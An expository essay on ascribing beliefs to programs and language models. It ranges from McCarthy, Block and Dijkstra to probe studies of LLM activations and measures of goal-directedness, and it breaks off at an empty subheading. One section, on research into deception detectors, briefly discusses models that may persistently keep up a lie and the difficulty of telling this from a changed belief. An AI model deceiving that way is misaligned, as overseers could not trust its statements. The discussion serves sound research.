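Representationalists hold that a belief is an inner state that has a content, such as that the room is cold, and helps to cause behaviour. On this view, two systems could behave identically although only one has beliefs. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, by the philosopher Ned Block (1981), describes a machine that seems to show how. Block was writing about intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, and was attacking the view that anything is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types to it.

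If a conversation lasts an hour and the two sides take turns typing one sentence each, only a finite number of conversations are possible. Block imagined a large team of programmers writing down every one in which the second speaker's replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding what his Aunt Bertha would say at each point, and storing the list in a machine. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence. It can continue for the full hour whatever the judge types, but Block wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its answers comes from the programmers. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves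 against the other.

The example also applies to belief. Someone talking to the machine could hardly find a better way to predict its replies than from what Aunt Bertha believes and wants, so by Dennett's standard the machine has her beliefs. If we are sure that it doesn't, we have to reject the standard. Block thought that an older argument had already shown that no single belief or desire can be defined by behaviour. For example, a man who wants ice cream will not take a cone if he suspects that it is full of axle grease. McCarthy and Dennett can accept this argument because they ascribe beliefs and goals together, but the machine is a harder case for Dennett.

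To work out how large such a machine would be, Block used an estimate that there are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He supposed that 10<sup>15</sup> of these make sense and that an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them. The list would then contain (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The programmers could save space by storing a branching tree with a single reply to each remark. Only the judge's fifty sentences would then multiply the possibilities, but the tree would still have 10<sup>750</sup> branches.

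Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. His reply is fair, and it applies equally to Dennett's claim about what belief is. Whether the machine could be built matters more to someone deciding how to talk about real programs. A real program that sustains long, sensible conversations can't be looking up its answers in a complete list, so it must produce them in some more efficient way, probably by using the same information in many of them. The program therefore likely has some inner structure, though that structure may not correspond to beliefs.

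Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had described the task of intelligence as avoiding searches that grow exponentially, so someone could add this requirement to the definition of intelligence. Block answered that this would concede his point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system. He also described a computer that works out the path of every particle in a person's body and types whatever the person would have typed. This machine could run for years by repeatedly solving the same equations, without any exponential search, but he thought it would be calculating particle paths rather than doing philosophy. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, challenges an earlier step in his argument. It argues that the list machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

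Block's machine is a weaker objection to McCarthy's position than to Dennett's, because McCarthy never defined belief by behaviour alone. His belief predicate B(s, p) applies to the internal state s, and he wanted beliefs to account for changes of state as well as outputs. Some of his six reasons would still apply to Block's machine. Ascribing Aunt Bertha's beliefs to it would help us predict its replies and would support general statements, such as that it never praises her nephew. Those beliefs would also be far easier to understand than 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations.

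However, ascribing beliefs to Block's machine would tell us almost nothing about its memory, where only its place in the list changes. It would be even less help with repairs. If a cash machine has a false belief about the date of a payment, a technician can look for the record that holds the date. If Block's machine gives the wrong date for Aunt Bertha's birthday, no single correction will remove the false belief, because the programmers wrote the date separately into every conversation that mentions it and may have got it right in some of them. Prediction can therefore succeed without the inner states that representationalists require, but finding faults depends on something like them.

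### Dijkstra on the programmer's imagination

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who worked on proving programs correct, thought that belief talk did practical harm. In *The fruits of misunderstanding* (1983), he called anthropomorphism the worst of the misleading analogies in computing, and objected to describing programs as "trying to do things", believing things and knowing things. He wrote that this language encourages programmers to identify with the program's execution, and so to understand the program by following it step by step. He argued that they should reason about its text as a mathematical object, ignoring for the moment that a computer can run it, just as they should study a huge set from its definition rather than by looking at "enough" of its members.

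Two years later, in *On anthropomorphism in science* (1985), he explained to an audience of philosophers how the errors arise. People see themselves as existing in time, he said, so a programmer who identifies with a program starts to imagine what might happen first and what might happen next. The result is "a combinatorial explosion of the number of cases to consider" and designs full of bugs. He once entered a conference lecture, heard the speaker say "When this guy wants to talk to that guy" about two components of a computer network, and quickly left.

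A simple example shows why a network worried Dijkstra. Suppose two cash machines serve the same account, and each takes ten steps to make a payment. Their steps can occur in 184,756 different orders. With a third machine, there are more than five trillion. A programmer who imagines being each machine in turn will try a few likely orders, and may miss one in which both machines read a balance of 40 dollars before either has recorded a payment, so that each pays out 40 dollars. Dijkstra would have the programmer prove from the program's text that no order of steps can overdraw the account.

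He also objected that we can't control which human associations come with a human word. In his mock history of physics, stones fall because they want to be at the centre of the earth, and heavier stones want it more. When Galileo discovers that heavier stones fall no faster, the theorist adds that they are also lazier. Someone who ascribes beliefs to a program could defend the ascription against every failure in the same way. McCarthy's conditions limit this to some extent by favouring fewer beliefs and beliefs that don't change too fast, but they are loose enough for a determined theorist to get round.

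The two men had much the same aim, to establish truths about a program without simulating it, but they disagreed about whether belief talk helps or hinders this. The rule that a cash machine never pays out money that it believes is not in the account covers every possible order of events without anyone having to picture one. It also helps explain the case of the two machines, where both obey the rule but the account is overdrawn because one machine's belief is out of date. The word "knows" doesn't have to bring a little person to mind either, since computer scientists have defined it formally in a way that covers all of a system's runs at once.

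Dijkstra argued from experience and did not compare programmers who talk about beliefs with programmers who don't. One of his examples was a group of computing scientists who spent several years on a distinction between the "responsibilities" of a component and the "obligations" of its environment before they found that it made no sense. The example shows that human terms can mislead experts, but not how often talk of beliefs does so. His alternative also suits people who have an exact specification and the skill to prove things from it, and a customer at a cash machine has neither.

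### When several sets of beliefs fit

The customer with the missing deposit says that the machine doesn't know about her 100 dollars. Someone else might say that it knows about them but has the goal of holding back new deposits until the night. Both accounts predict that the machine will refuse to pay today and will pay tomorrow. If the machine prints a balance of 40 dollars, the second account also needs a goal of deceiving the customer, and McCarthy's conditions count against it. But if the machine prints no balance, its behaviour may never show which account is right. The difference would matter to a technician, because only the first account implies a fault in how the machine receives information about deposits.

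Searle took the problem much further by writing that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word-processing program, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same formal structure as the program. If he were right, and if a system's program determined its beliefs, we could find any beliefs we liked in a wall. A review of Drew McDermott's book *Mind and Mechanism* quotes Searle's remark and credits McDermott with refuting it.

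McCarthy answered that arbitrary interpretations have to be about as long as whatever they interpret. To find Wordstar in the wall, someone would have to list which movements of molecules count as which steps of the program, and would need a new entry for every new step, so the list would predict nothing. McCarthy also preferred a belief predicate that applies to a family of machines over one that applies to a single machine, and this list would fit only one wall for a few seconds.

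His comparison with solving a cryptogram covers the more plausible rivals, and Claude Shannon's theory of codes lets us quantify it. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26!, or about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, possible keys, so identifying the right one takes about 88 bits of information. Because English is so predictable, each letter of a coded message supplies roughly 3.2 of those bits, and after about 28 letters (88 ÷ 3.2) we should expect only one key to give sensible English. The thermostat sends only two different messages to the furnace, so it is like a cryptogram too short to have a single solution, and it is unsurprising that two sets of beliefs fit it.

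McCarthy also argued that if we could often ascribe very different sets of beliefs to a person equally well, we would notice "unresolvable ambiguities in our ascriptions of belief to our acquaintances", and that on the whole we don't.

This argument doesn't extend to systems that are unlike people. A codebreaker can recognise the right solution because she knows what English looks like, and we can recognise a sensible set of human beliefs because we know roughly what people want, what they notice and what they conclude from it. With a program whose goals no person has ever had, we are more like a codebreaker who doesn't know the language of the message. A longer message helps her little if she can't tell sense from nonsense. McCarthy's conditions partly fill the gap, because they describe what any set of beliefs should be like, but he deliberately made them loose.

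McCarthy mentioned a case that could serve as a check on his conditions for ascribing beliefs. If a program stores sentences in its memory and decides what to do by drawing inferences from them, we know which beliefs its designers put in. He admitted that it would be embarrassing if an entirely different set of beliefs met his conditions equally well. Today's language models contain no such list of sentences, so researchers making a similar check must look for inner belief states in other ways.

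### Shanahan on language models

Murray Shanahan, an artificial intelligence researcher at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, raised a related concern in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He worried that language models answer so fluently that people may take statements about what the models "think" literally. Like Dennett, he considered it useful shorthand to say that a phone or a watch thinks something, and harmless because nobody tries to reason with a watch.

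If we ask a model who first walked on the moon, it answers "Neil Armstrong". According to Shanahan, we have really asked which words are likely to come next, given the patterns in a vast body of human writing. He accepted that the model encodes knowledge. But he thought that belief in the full sense requires being able to tell truth from falsehood by reference to the world, and that a bare model that predicts the next word cannot do this. He thought a larger system, built around a model and able to check its answers, might come closer to having beliefs.

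In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions. The chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers questions about it, and finally names it, say as a mouse. If the user regenerates the last answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. "It was thinking of a mouse" would then be a false description of its state during the game, although it fits everything the chatbot said. A system that first wrote its choice in a private note would be different, because the note would show which object it had chosen.

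Some readers took Shanahan's first paper to mean that language models only predict words. He rejected that reading in a short clarification in 2024, explaining that his project, in the spirit of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, concerned the use and misuse of words, not the ultimate nature of the models. This brings him closer to McCarthy than to Searle. His remaining worry is that listeners may draw conclusions from "the model believes" that would be right for a person but wrong for the model.

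### Where the two sides expect different facts

Searle and Dennett disagree partly about what a belief is, and no experiment on programs is likely to settle that. But each of McCarthy's six reasons also depends on a factual question, and defenders and critics would expect different answers to it.

1. *Describing a hidden state.* When we ascribe a belief from the outside, does anything in the program's memory correspond to it? In the game of twenty questions, nothing need correspond to the belief about the mouse.
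2. *Predicting without simulation.* Do people who reason from a program's beliefs predict it better than people who have the same information and use a plainer description?
3. *Deriving general statements.* Can we prove statements about what a program believes or knows for every possible run, or do we end up going through the runs case by case, as Dijkstra feared?
4. *Understanding the program.* Do people who think of a program in terms of beliefs understand it correctly, or do they bring in human associations that don't apply?
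5. *Finding faults.* Does a mistaken answer usually have one source that a technician can find and correct, or do programs contain scattered errors, like the wrong birthdays in Block's list?
6. *Comparing programs.* Would two observers, working separately, find the same differences in belief between two programs, even when neither program is much like a person?

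## Describing a state that cannot be observed directly

McCarthy's first reason concerns someone who has a program's listing but can't look into its memory. If she ascribes a belief to the program, she tells a listener which states it might be in. If the program has a very small memory, we can count those states.

### A delivery cart with 120 states

Suppose a program steers a cart that takes parcels from a building's mail room to a laboratory. Its memory has four cells, which record:

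- where the cart is (mail room, corridor, front desk or laboratory)
- whether it is carrying a parcel
- the state of the laboratory door (locked, unlocked or unknown)
- the battery's charge, from 1 to 5

The memory can therefore be in 4 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 120 states. An empty cart heads for the mail room. So does a loaded cart whose charge is down to 1, because the charger is there. Any other loaded cart heads for the laboratory, unless the door cell contains "locked", in which case it heads for the front desk to find someone with a key.

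| What an observer knows | Possible states | Next stop: mail room | Next stop: front desk | Next stop: laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the listing | 120 | 72 | 16 | 32 |
| The cart believes the door is locked | 40 | 24 | 16 | 0 |
| It believes this and is carrying a parcel | 20 | 4 | 16 | 0 |

If all the states are equally likely, identifying the exact one takes about 6.9 bits of information. "It believes the door is locked" supplies about 1.6 of those bits, which is enough to rule out a trip to the laboratory. Someone who can also see a parcel on the cart can be fairly confident that the cart will go to the front desk. People can also infer the belief from the cart's behaviour. A receptionist who sees a loaded cart set off towards her desk with plenty of charge can tell that it believes the door is locked, without ever having seen its memory.

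We can say that a program believes something without specifying which memory cells hold the fact. Suppose the lock has a button on each side of the door, and pressing either one locks an unlocked door or unlocks a locked one. Another version of the program has no door cell. One cell records whether people have pressed the inside button an odd or an even number of times, and another does the same for the outside button. If the door started unlocked, it is locked now when one number is odd and the other even. You may not be able to tell anything about the door from either cell alone, but "it believes the door is locked" describes this cart as accurately as the first one.

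For the first version, someone reading the listing could say that the door cell contains "locked", which is as short as stating the belief and more exact. The belief is the better description for the receptionist, who doesn't know how the programmer arranged the memory, or for anyone talking about both versions at once. Its advantage grows quickly with the size of the memory. A kilobyte can be in about 10<sup>2466</sup> states, and people who know something about such a memory rarely know its full contents.

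Now suppose a cleaner unlocks the door and the cart receives no signal. We can still correctly say that the cart believes the door is locked, and predict that it will go to the front desk, even though the door is unlocked.

### Information that is always true

We could try to describe the cart's state by the information it contains, without mentioning beliefs. In the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence usually said a machine knew a fact if it stored a sentence expressing it or could derive one from other stored sentences. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, called this a "very limited conception" and contrasted it with his own approach, situated automata. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, defined knowledge as a correlation between a machine's state and its surroundings.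 A machine in state s carries the information that p if p holds in every situation in which s can occur.

Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, gave a formal version. A world w is one possible history of the machine and its surroundings, and w(a, t) is the value of memory location a at time t in that history. A proposition is the set of all pairs (w, t) at which it is true. If location a now has the value v, we collect all the pairs at which it has that value:

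M(v) = {(w, t) : w(a, t) = v}

The location carries the information p if every pair in M(v) also belongs to p. The actual world and the present moment form one of the pairs in M(v), so any information the location carries must be true now. A machine therefore can't have false information, though it can lack information.

This is why the account covers knowledge but not false belief. If cleaners sometimes unlock doors without reporting it, the cart's door cell will sometimes contain "locked" while the door is open. Because such errors are possible, the cell never carries the information that the door is locked, even when it is. It carries only weaker information, such as that the door was locked when the cart last received a report about it.

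A machine can carry information without storing it as a sentence. If one location carries p and another carries q, the two together carry "p and q". In the second version of the cart, one cell might carry the information that the inside count is odd, and the other that the outside count is even. If the counts are always right, the two cells together carry the information that the door is locked.

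The definition also lets an engineer start with the information she wants and build a machine to carry it. A 1994 survey page, *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, quotes an example from Leslie Kaelbling. The programmer specifies that it is raining whenever an input bit is on, that rain makes the ground wet, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. She asks for an output bit that means the ground is wet, and a compiler designs the circuit. With a second input for sunshine, the circuit could be a single bit of memory that turns on when the rain bit does and stays on until the sun appears. The compiler does all the reasoning about rain and wet ground before the circuit runs.

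Rosenschein and Kaelbling gave a proof that the state of such a machine always represents something true about its surroundings, as long as its inputs are accurate. The first state represents something true at the start. Each new state represents what must follow from the information in the old state and the latest input, so if both are accurate, the new state is too. If the rain sensor sticks, the machine is in a situation that the designer didn't include among the possible ones, and the proof no longer applies.

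Knowledge in this sense obeys a logic called S5, in which whatever a machine knows is true, it knows everything that follows from what it knows, and it knows what it does and doesn't know. The last property holds because the machine's state alone determines what it knows, so it knows the same things in every situation where it is in that state. McCarthy had wanted to allow for a program that believes a tape is rewound without believing that it believes this, but in S5 a machine that knows something also knows that it knows it. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, called this notion of knowledge "external" and showed that its properties depend in subtle ways on what we assume about the system.

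The definition can credit a machine with information it never uses. If the cart's battery takes at least six hours to run down, a charge of 1 carries the information that the cart left its charger at least six hours ago. Nothing in the program depends on this information, so under McCarthy's preference for fewer beliefs, it would not count as one the cart holds.

"Believes" therefore adds to "contains the information" that the belief may be false and that the program acts on it. If the cart contains the information that the door is locked, we can conclude that the door is locked, but if it only believes this, we can conclude only how the cart is likely to behave.

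Rosenschein and Kaelbling also described an extension to probabilities, in which a state makes a condition likely instead of certain. A state can then be misleading on a particular occasion, but information becomes harder to combine. The door cell might make it 95% likely that the door is locked, while another cell recording that the cleaners are at work makes it much more likely that the door is open. The designer can no longer work out what each part of the memory represents and simply combine the results. In their approach, the designer sets limits on how far such probabilities can move as more of the state becomes known.

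### Networks that we can read but not understand

The obstacle with the cart was access to its memory, but engineers can read every number in a trained neural network and still not know what the numbers represent. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then changes the list and adds information from earlier tokens. The model uses the final list to calculate how likely each possible next token is. Its weights, the numbers that control these calculations, stay fixed after training. Its activations, the lists at each layer, vary with the text and make up most of its state in McCarthy's sense.

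*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) argued that we should look for a model's beliefs in its activations. We can find out which of two things a person thinks more likely by offering her a dollar if she picks the right one, but a language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models which did little except produce text showed too little behaviour for observers to infer their beliefs from it. Access to the activations partly makes up for this, since researchers can read any activation, change it, and see how the model's behaviour changes.

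The usual tool for reading activations is a probe, a simple classifier trained on them. Researchers run a model on many sentences known to be true or false, record its activations at one layer, and train the probe to tell from these activations alone whether each sentence is true. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares this with methods that read information from patterns in brain scans. It describes a probe on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, that correctly classified 94% of unambiguous true and false statements. In later layers, the information either disappeared or took a form that a simple classifier couldn't read. A model that gives a wrong answer may therefore have represented the truth at an earlier layer.

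A probe might succeed by learning to solve the task itself. To check for this, *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared probes on DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, as it worked on multiple-choice questions. The best type of probe was right 88% of the time, but only 28% when the experimenters trained it on random labels, so it was mostly reading something already present in the model. A simpler linear probe was right only 32% of the time. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, because a different probe might find it.

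### Four standards for a belief

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards, each a matter of degree, that a representation should meet before we treat it as a belief.

*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right where we expect the model to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. Accuracy alone is not enough, because many other properties coincide with truth in any set of well-settled facts, such as being easy to verify online. In an earlier study, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained the probes on some other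 negated sentences. The probes had evidently been detecting something that coincided with truth only in sentences without "not".

*Coherence* requires the beliefs to fit together. If the model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change the result. The same method of measuring belief should also work on combined sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer should be confident that it is either even or odd. Coherence alone is not enough, because judgments about what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as judgments about what is true.

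*Uniformity* requires one method of reading beliefs to work for every subject. A probe that works for numbers but not for cities would be little help with a new topic, where we most want to know what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein mentioned, as weak evidence against uniformity, that the pattern marking truth seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They called uniformity a pragmatic standard, since it partly depends on how good our methods are.

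*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation as an agent relies on a belief. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers change its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, it should give worse advice, such as to take a newspaper. This standard comes closest to the representationalist demand that a belief help cause behaviour. It is hard to test in general because nobody fully understands how a model produces its output, and because a false belief could affect an honest model and a deceptive one differently.

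Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes, with controls, on two kinds of activation: the running lists that pass from layer to layer, and the output of single attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Large models did well on accuracy. Shifting activations along the direction that a probe associated with truth reliably changed the models' behaviour, which supports use. Training on varied data gave directions that worked across subjects, which supports uniformity. The results were especially good for single heads.

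Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence. They measured it by calibrating the probes, so that the scores could serve as degrees of belief, and by testing the probes on datasets they hadn't been trained on. They concluded that the models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, which identifies mental states by the roles they play. But moderate coherence limits what we can infer from attributing a belief to a model. If we hear that a person believes the door is locked, we assume she would deny that it is open, but we can't safely assume the same of a model without checking.

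*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) gives the clearest reason to say that a model believes something rather than merely contains the information. It examined when models take back wrong answers. Probes indicated that models tended to represent the answers they stood by as correct and the ones they took back as incorrect, even when this didn't match the facts. Shifting the activations towards "correct" made models take back fewer answers, while shifting them towards "incorrect" made them take back many more and encouraged them to first produce details for checking the answer, such as a person's birthplace.

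A model that stands by a wrong answer is in a state that usually accompanies right answers, and this state makes it behave as though the answer were right. The model can't have the information that the answer is right, because the answer is wrong. Saying that the model believes its answer is correct describes the state accurately and explains why the model doesn't correct itself.

### Beliefs that change with the conversation

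The same model may appear to believe different things in different conversations. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, showed that it can be hard to tell whether a prompt has changed a model's belief or only made it play a role.

In one example, the prompt told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. When the president asked whether the documents were safe, the model answered as if writing a story, starting "I snap to attention". Nearly all the models tested judged prompts like this much less plausible than prompts from real users. When told that it could stop role-playing and asked about itself, Gemini almost always said that it was Gemini.

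They then told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This time, it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, though strong evidence that it couldn't be Qwen sometimes worked. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, so they concluded that the first prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, rather than just giving it an instruction to obey.

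Their conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on what Gemini said, and Gemini would say the same things if it were playing a part very persistently. Asking the model again in different words is often enough to find out what it believes, but this fails if the model is keeping up a lie. Probes don't easily settle the matter either, because capable models can keep track of what a character in a story believes separately from what the story presents as true, so a probe might detect what is true in the story instead of in the world. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that a truth probe's output for a statement depends on the preceding sentences, and often shifts even when those sentences have no bearing on whether the statement is true.

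A change of belief isn't a fault in itself. A person who woke up in hospital with no memory might believe whatever name the nurses gave her, and Gemini likewise had little besides the prompt to go on. McCarthy asked only that beliefs change reasonably and not too fast. Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether a model's beliefs must stay stable over time. They pointed out that a standard model starts each conversation in the same state and remembers nothing from earlier ones.

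McCarthy's first reason applies even to a belief that lasts for only one conversation, because attributing the belief is meant to describe the program's state at a given moment. Gemini doesn't generally believe it is Qwen, but it may believe so in a particular conversation. Someone who is told this can expect that Gemini will probably name Alibaba when asked who made it.

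## Predicting behaviour without running the program

McCarthy's second reason for ascribing beliefs to a program is that they let us predict its behaviour when simulation would be too slow, or when we don't know enough about the program's surroundings to simulate them. For example, we can predict without running Gemini that it will name Alibaba.

Simulating a program's surroundings is often harder than running the program. The delivery cart's program is easy to run, but working out by simulation where the cart will be at noon would also require simulating the people who send parcels and lock doors. A receptionist who knows that the loaded cart believes the door is locked can expect it at her desk without any simulation. Likewise, a language model usually answers within seconds or minutes, so anyone who knows exactly what a user will type can run the model and see its answer. But a forecast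 helps someone who doesn't know the wording yet, or who has to decide in advance whether to trust the model with thousands of questions.

### Robots in the Game of Life

McCarthy also described a case in which everyone has complete information. He set it in the Game of Life, the grid of cells that Dennett later used for his chess computer. Each cell has eight neighbours. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on if two or three are. All other cells are off at the next step. The mathematician John Conway, who invented the game, and the programmer Bill Gosper had shown that patterns of these cells could form general-purpose computers that reproduce themselves.

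McCarthy imagined several of these computers on one grid, programmed to study their world, communicate, and pursue goals together or in competition. He called them Life robots. Every robot knows the rule and can read a record of the grid's starting state. McCarthy let the robots read this record in two ways, as a description of the world and as a description of the record itself. Otherwise, the record might seem to need a description of itself, then a description of that description, and so on forever.

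The robots can reconstruct any amount of their world's history, but they can never catch up with the present. If a robot takes 1,000 steps to work out the next state of one cell, and the grid has a million active cells, the robot needs a billion steps to simulate one step of its world.

Some patterns can be predicted without computing every step, such as a pattern that never changes or a lone glider, a small shape that travels steadily across the grid. But McCarthy argued that no shortcut works for every pattern. If one did, somebody could build a robot that used it to forecast whether the robot itself would turn left or right at some later step, and then turned the other way, making the forecast wrong. McCarthy didn't write out the details, but he noted that they would resemble the standard proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

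He then claimed, "without any idea of how to give a mathematical proof", that to succeed among the others, a robot will need programs that ascribe beliefs and purposes to them and predict that they will do whatever they believe will achieve their goals. He suggested that a designer could build these programs in, or that the robot could learn them from experience, derive them from the rule and the starting state, or discover by experiment how other robots are made. The robot could not derive them from the rule alone, because Life cells can form infinitely many kinds of robot.

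The provable part of the argument does not favour forecasts based on beliefs over other kinds. The disobedient robot would defeat any method of forecasting, including one based on beliefs, if it could apply that method to itself in time. The proof shows that every fast method must sometimes fail, but not which method fails least. A robot might forecast well by remembering that one neighbour always turns left at an obstacle, or by keeping statistics on all its neighbours. The proof also applies only to forecasters inside the grid. Someone outside it with a fast enough computer could run the whole world ahead of time, because the robots would never see her forecast.

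McCarthy's claim is still plausible. If the robots' goals stay the same while their circumstances keep changing, a list of past habits will soon be out of date, but knowing what a robot wants and believes will still help. We can test whether this is true of a particular kind of program.

### Measuring what the beliefs add

A prediction based on a program's supposed beliefs can be right every time and still be no better than one made without them. Shoham gives the example of a light switch. We can predict what it will do by saying that it transmits current when it believes we want it to, but we can predict this just as well from how the switch works. To find out whether attributing beliefs to a program helps, we have to compare the predictions with ones that don't use beliefs.

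*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a formal way to compare describing a system as a device with describing it as an agent. The paper describes a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from a system's behaviour alone, the probability that the system is an agent, and illustrates the method with an object moving around a small grid.

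According to Bayes' rule, the odds between two descriptions after we observe some behaviour are the earlier odds multiplied by how much more probable one description made that behaviour:

P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = [P(agent) / P(device)] × [P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)]

Suppose a dot takes five steps along a row, each towards the square at the end. A device that chose among four directions at random would take each step with probability 0.25, while an agent that wanted to reach that square might take each with probability 0.9. The five steps are then (0.9 ÷ 0.25)<sup>5</sup>, or about 605, times as probable if the dot is that agent. But we chose the goal after watching the dot. If any of 16 squares on the grid could have been the goal, we should divide by 16, which leaves odds of about 38 to 1 in favour of the agent.

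The result would change if the device were a dot that always moves right. Such a dot would take these five steps with certainty, so "it always moves right" is a better description than "it wants to reach the last square". If somebody then puts a wall in the row and the dot goes round it, the first description fails and the second becomes the better one.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure that starts from a particular goal. For each level of success at the goal, we find the most random way of behaving that would achieve it, so that we assume nothing about the system except its goal and how well it does. The system's score depends on how much better the best of these predicts its behaviour than random guessing does. For example, suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two options, and 90% of the time it picks the one that serves the goal. Random guessing leaves one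 bit of uncertainty about each choice, while knowing the goal and the success rate leaves about 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits. If the program chose by flipping a coin, the gain would be zero.

By this measure, a light switch would score very highly for the goal of passing current whenever its lever is on. But random guessing is a weak baseline, and a simple mechanical description predicts the switch's behaviour as well as attributing a goal does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the definition on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that goal-directedness has no objective measure. This is a problem for Dennett's view that the success of the intentional stance is an objective fact about a system. It is less of a problem for McCarthy, whose second reason concerns what a particular person can predict with the information and time she has.

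### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether ascribing beliefs to language models helps predict their behaviour. They inferred a single number from some of a model's answers about a case, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the model's other answers about the same case.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

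- *Medicine.* The model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, including age, weight and medical history, and considers whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- *A game.* In Werewolf, some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them by discussion. The model reads what one player could see of a game between advanced language models, and considers whether another player is a werewolf.
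- *Science.* The model reads the materials of a social science experiment with two conditions, and considers whether condition A produced a higher average result than condition B.

Each model received 16 prompts about every case. Three called for an estimate of how likely the event was, one as a number, one as one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as one of five ranges. The other 13 called for a decision. One of these gave no rule for deciding, and the other 12 stated a threshold, the terms of a bet or the costs of errors.

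Smolin and Wilder matched these 12 prompts in groups of three, so that the same degree of belief should lead to the same decision in all three. In one group, the model is told in the first prompt to screen a patient if the chance of disease is at least a third. In the second, it is offered a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. In the third, it is asked whether to screen the patient, assuming that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one. The table shows what the model should decide in this group for two degrees of belief.

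| Prompt | Belief that the patient is ill: 40% | Belief that the patient is ill: 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Screen if the chance is at least 33.3% | 40% is above the threshold: screen | 20% is below it: don't screen |
| Win 2 points if ill, lose 1 if not | 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.2: accept | 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4: decline |
| A missed illness costs 2, a needless screening costs 1 | Not screening costs 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average, screening costs 0.6: screen | Not screening costs 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average, screening costs 0.8: don't screen |

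If p is the chance of disease, the bet and the weighted errors both break even when 2p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/3. In general, a ratio of r to 1 gives a threshold of 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The equivalence holds for someone who cares only about the average result, but not for someone who dislikes risk.

They called the inferred number z. It runs from 0 to 1, and the formula uses its log-odds, logit(z) = ln(z/(1 − z)). The probability that the model says yes to decision j is given by:

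logit Pr(yes to j) = α<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> × logit(z), with β<sub>j</sub> greater than 0

The larger β<sub>j</sub> is, the more sharply the model switches from no to yes as its belief grows, and the closer it comes to applying a strict threshold. Together, α<sub>j</sub> and β<sub>j</sub> determine where it switches. For example, if β is 3 and α is ln 8, the odds of a yes are 8 × (z/(1 − z))<sup>3</sup>. The model then says yes 11% of the time at a belief of 20%, half the time at a belief of a third, and 89% of the time at a belief of 50%. To make z a probability rather than an arbitrary score, Smolin and Wilder assumed that the probabilities a model states vary randomly around z.

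The condition that β<sub>j</sub> is positive matters because, without restrictions, a single number could encode any pattern of answers. Wilder argued in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that we can make sense of any behaviour by ascribing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences, so we need some standard for how beliefs ought to relate to actions. Here, the standard is that a model should never become less likely to screen a patient as it becomes more confident that the patient is ill.

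#### What the forecasts achieved

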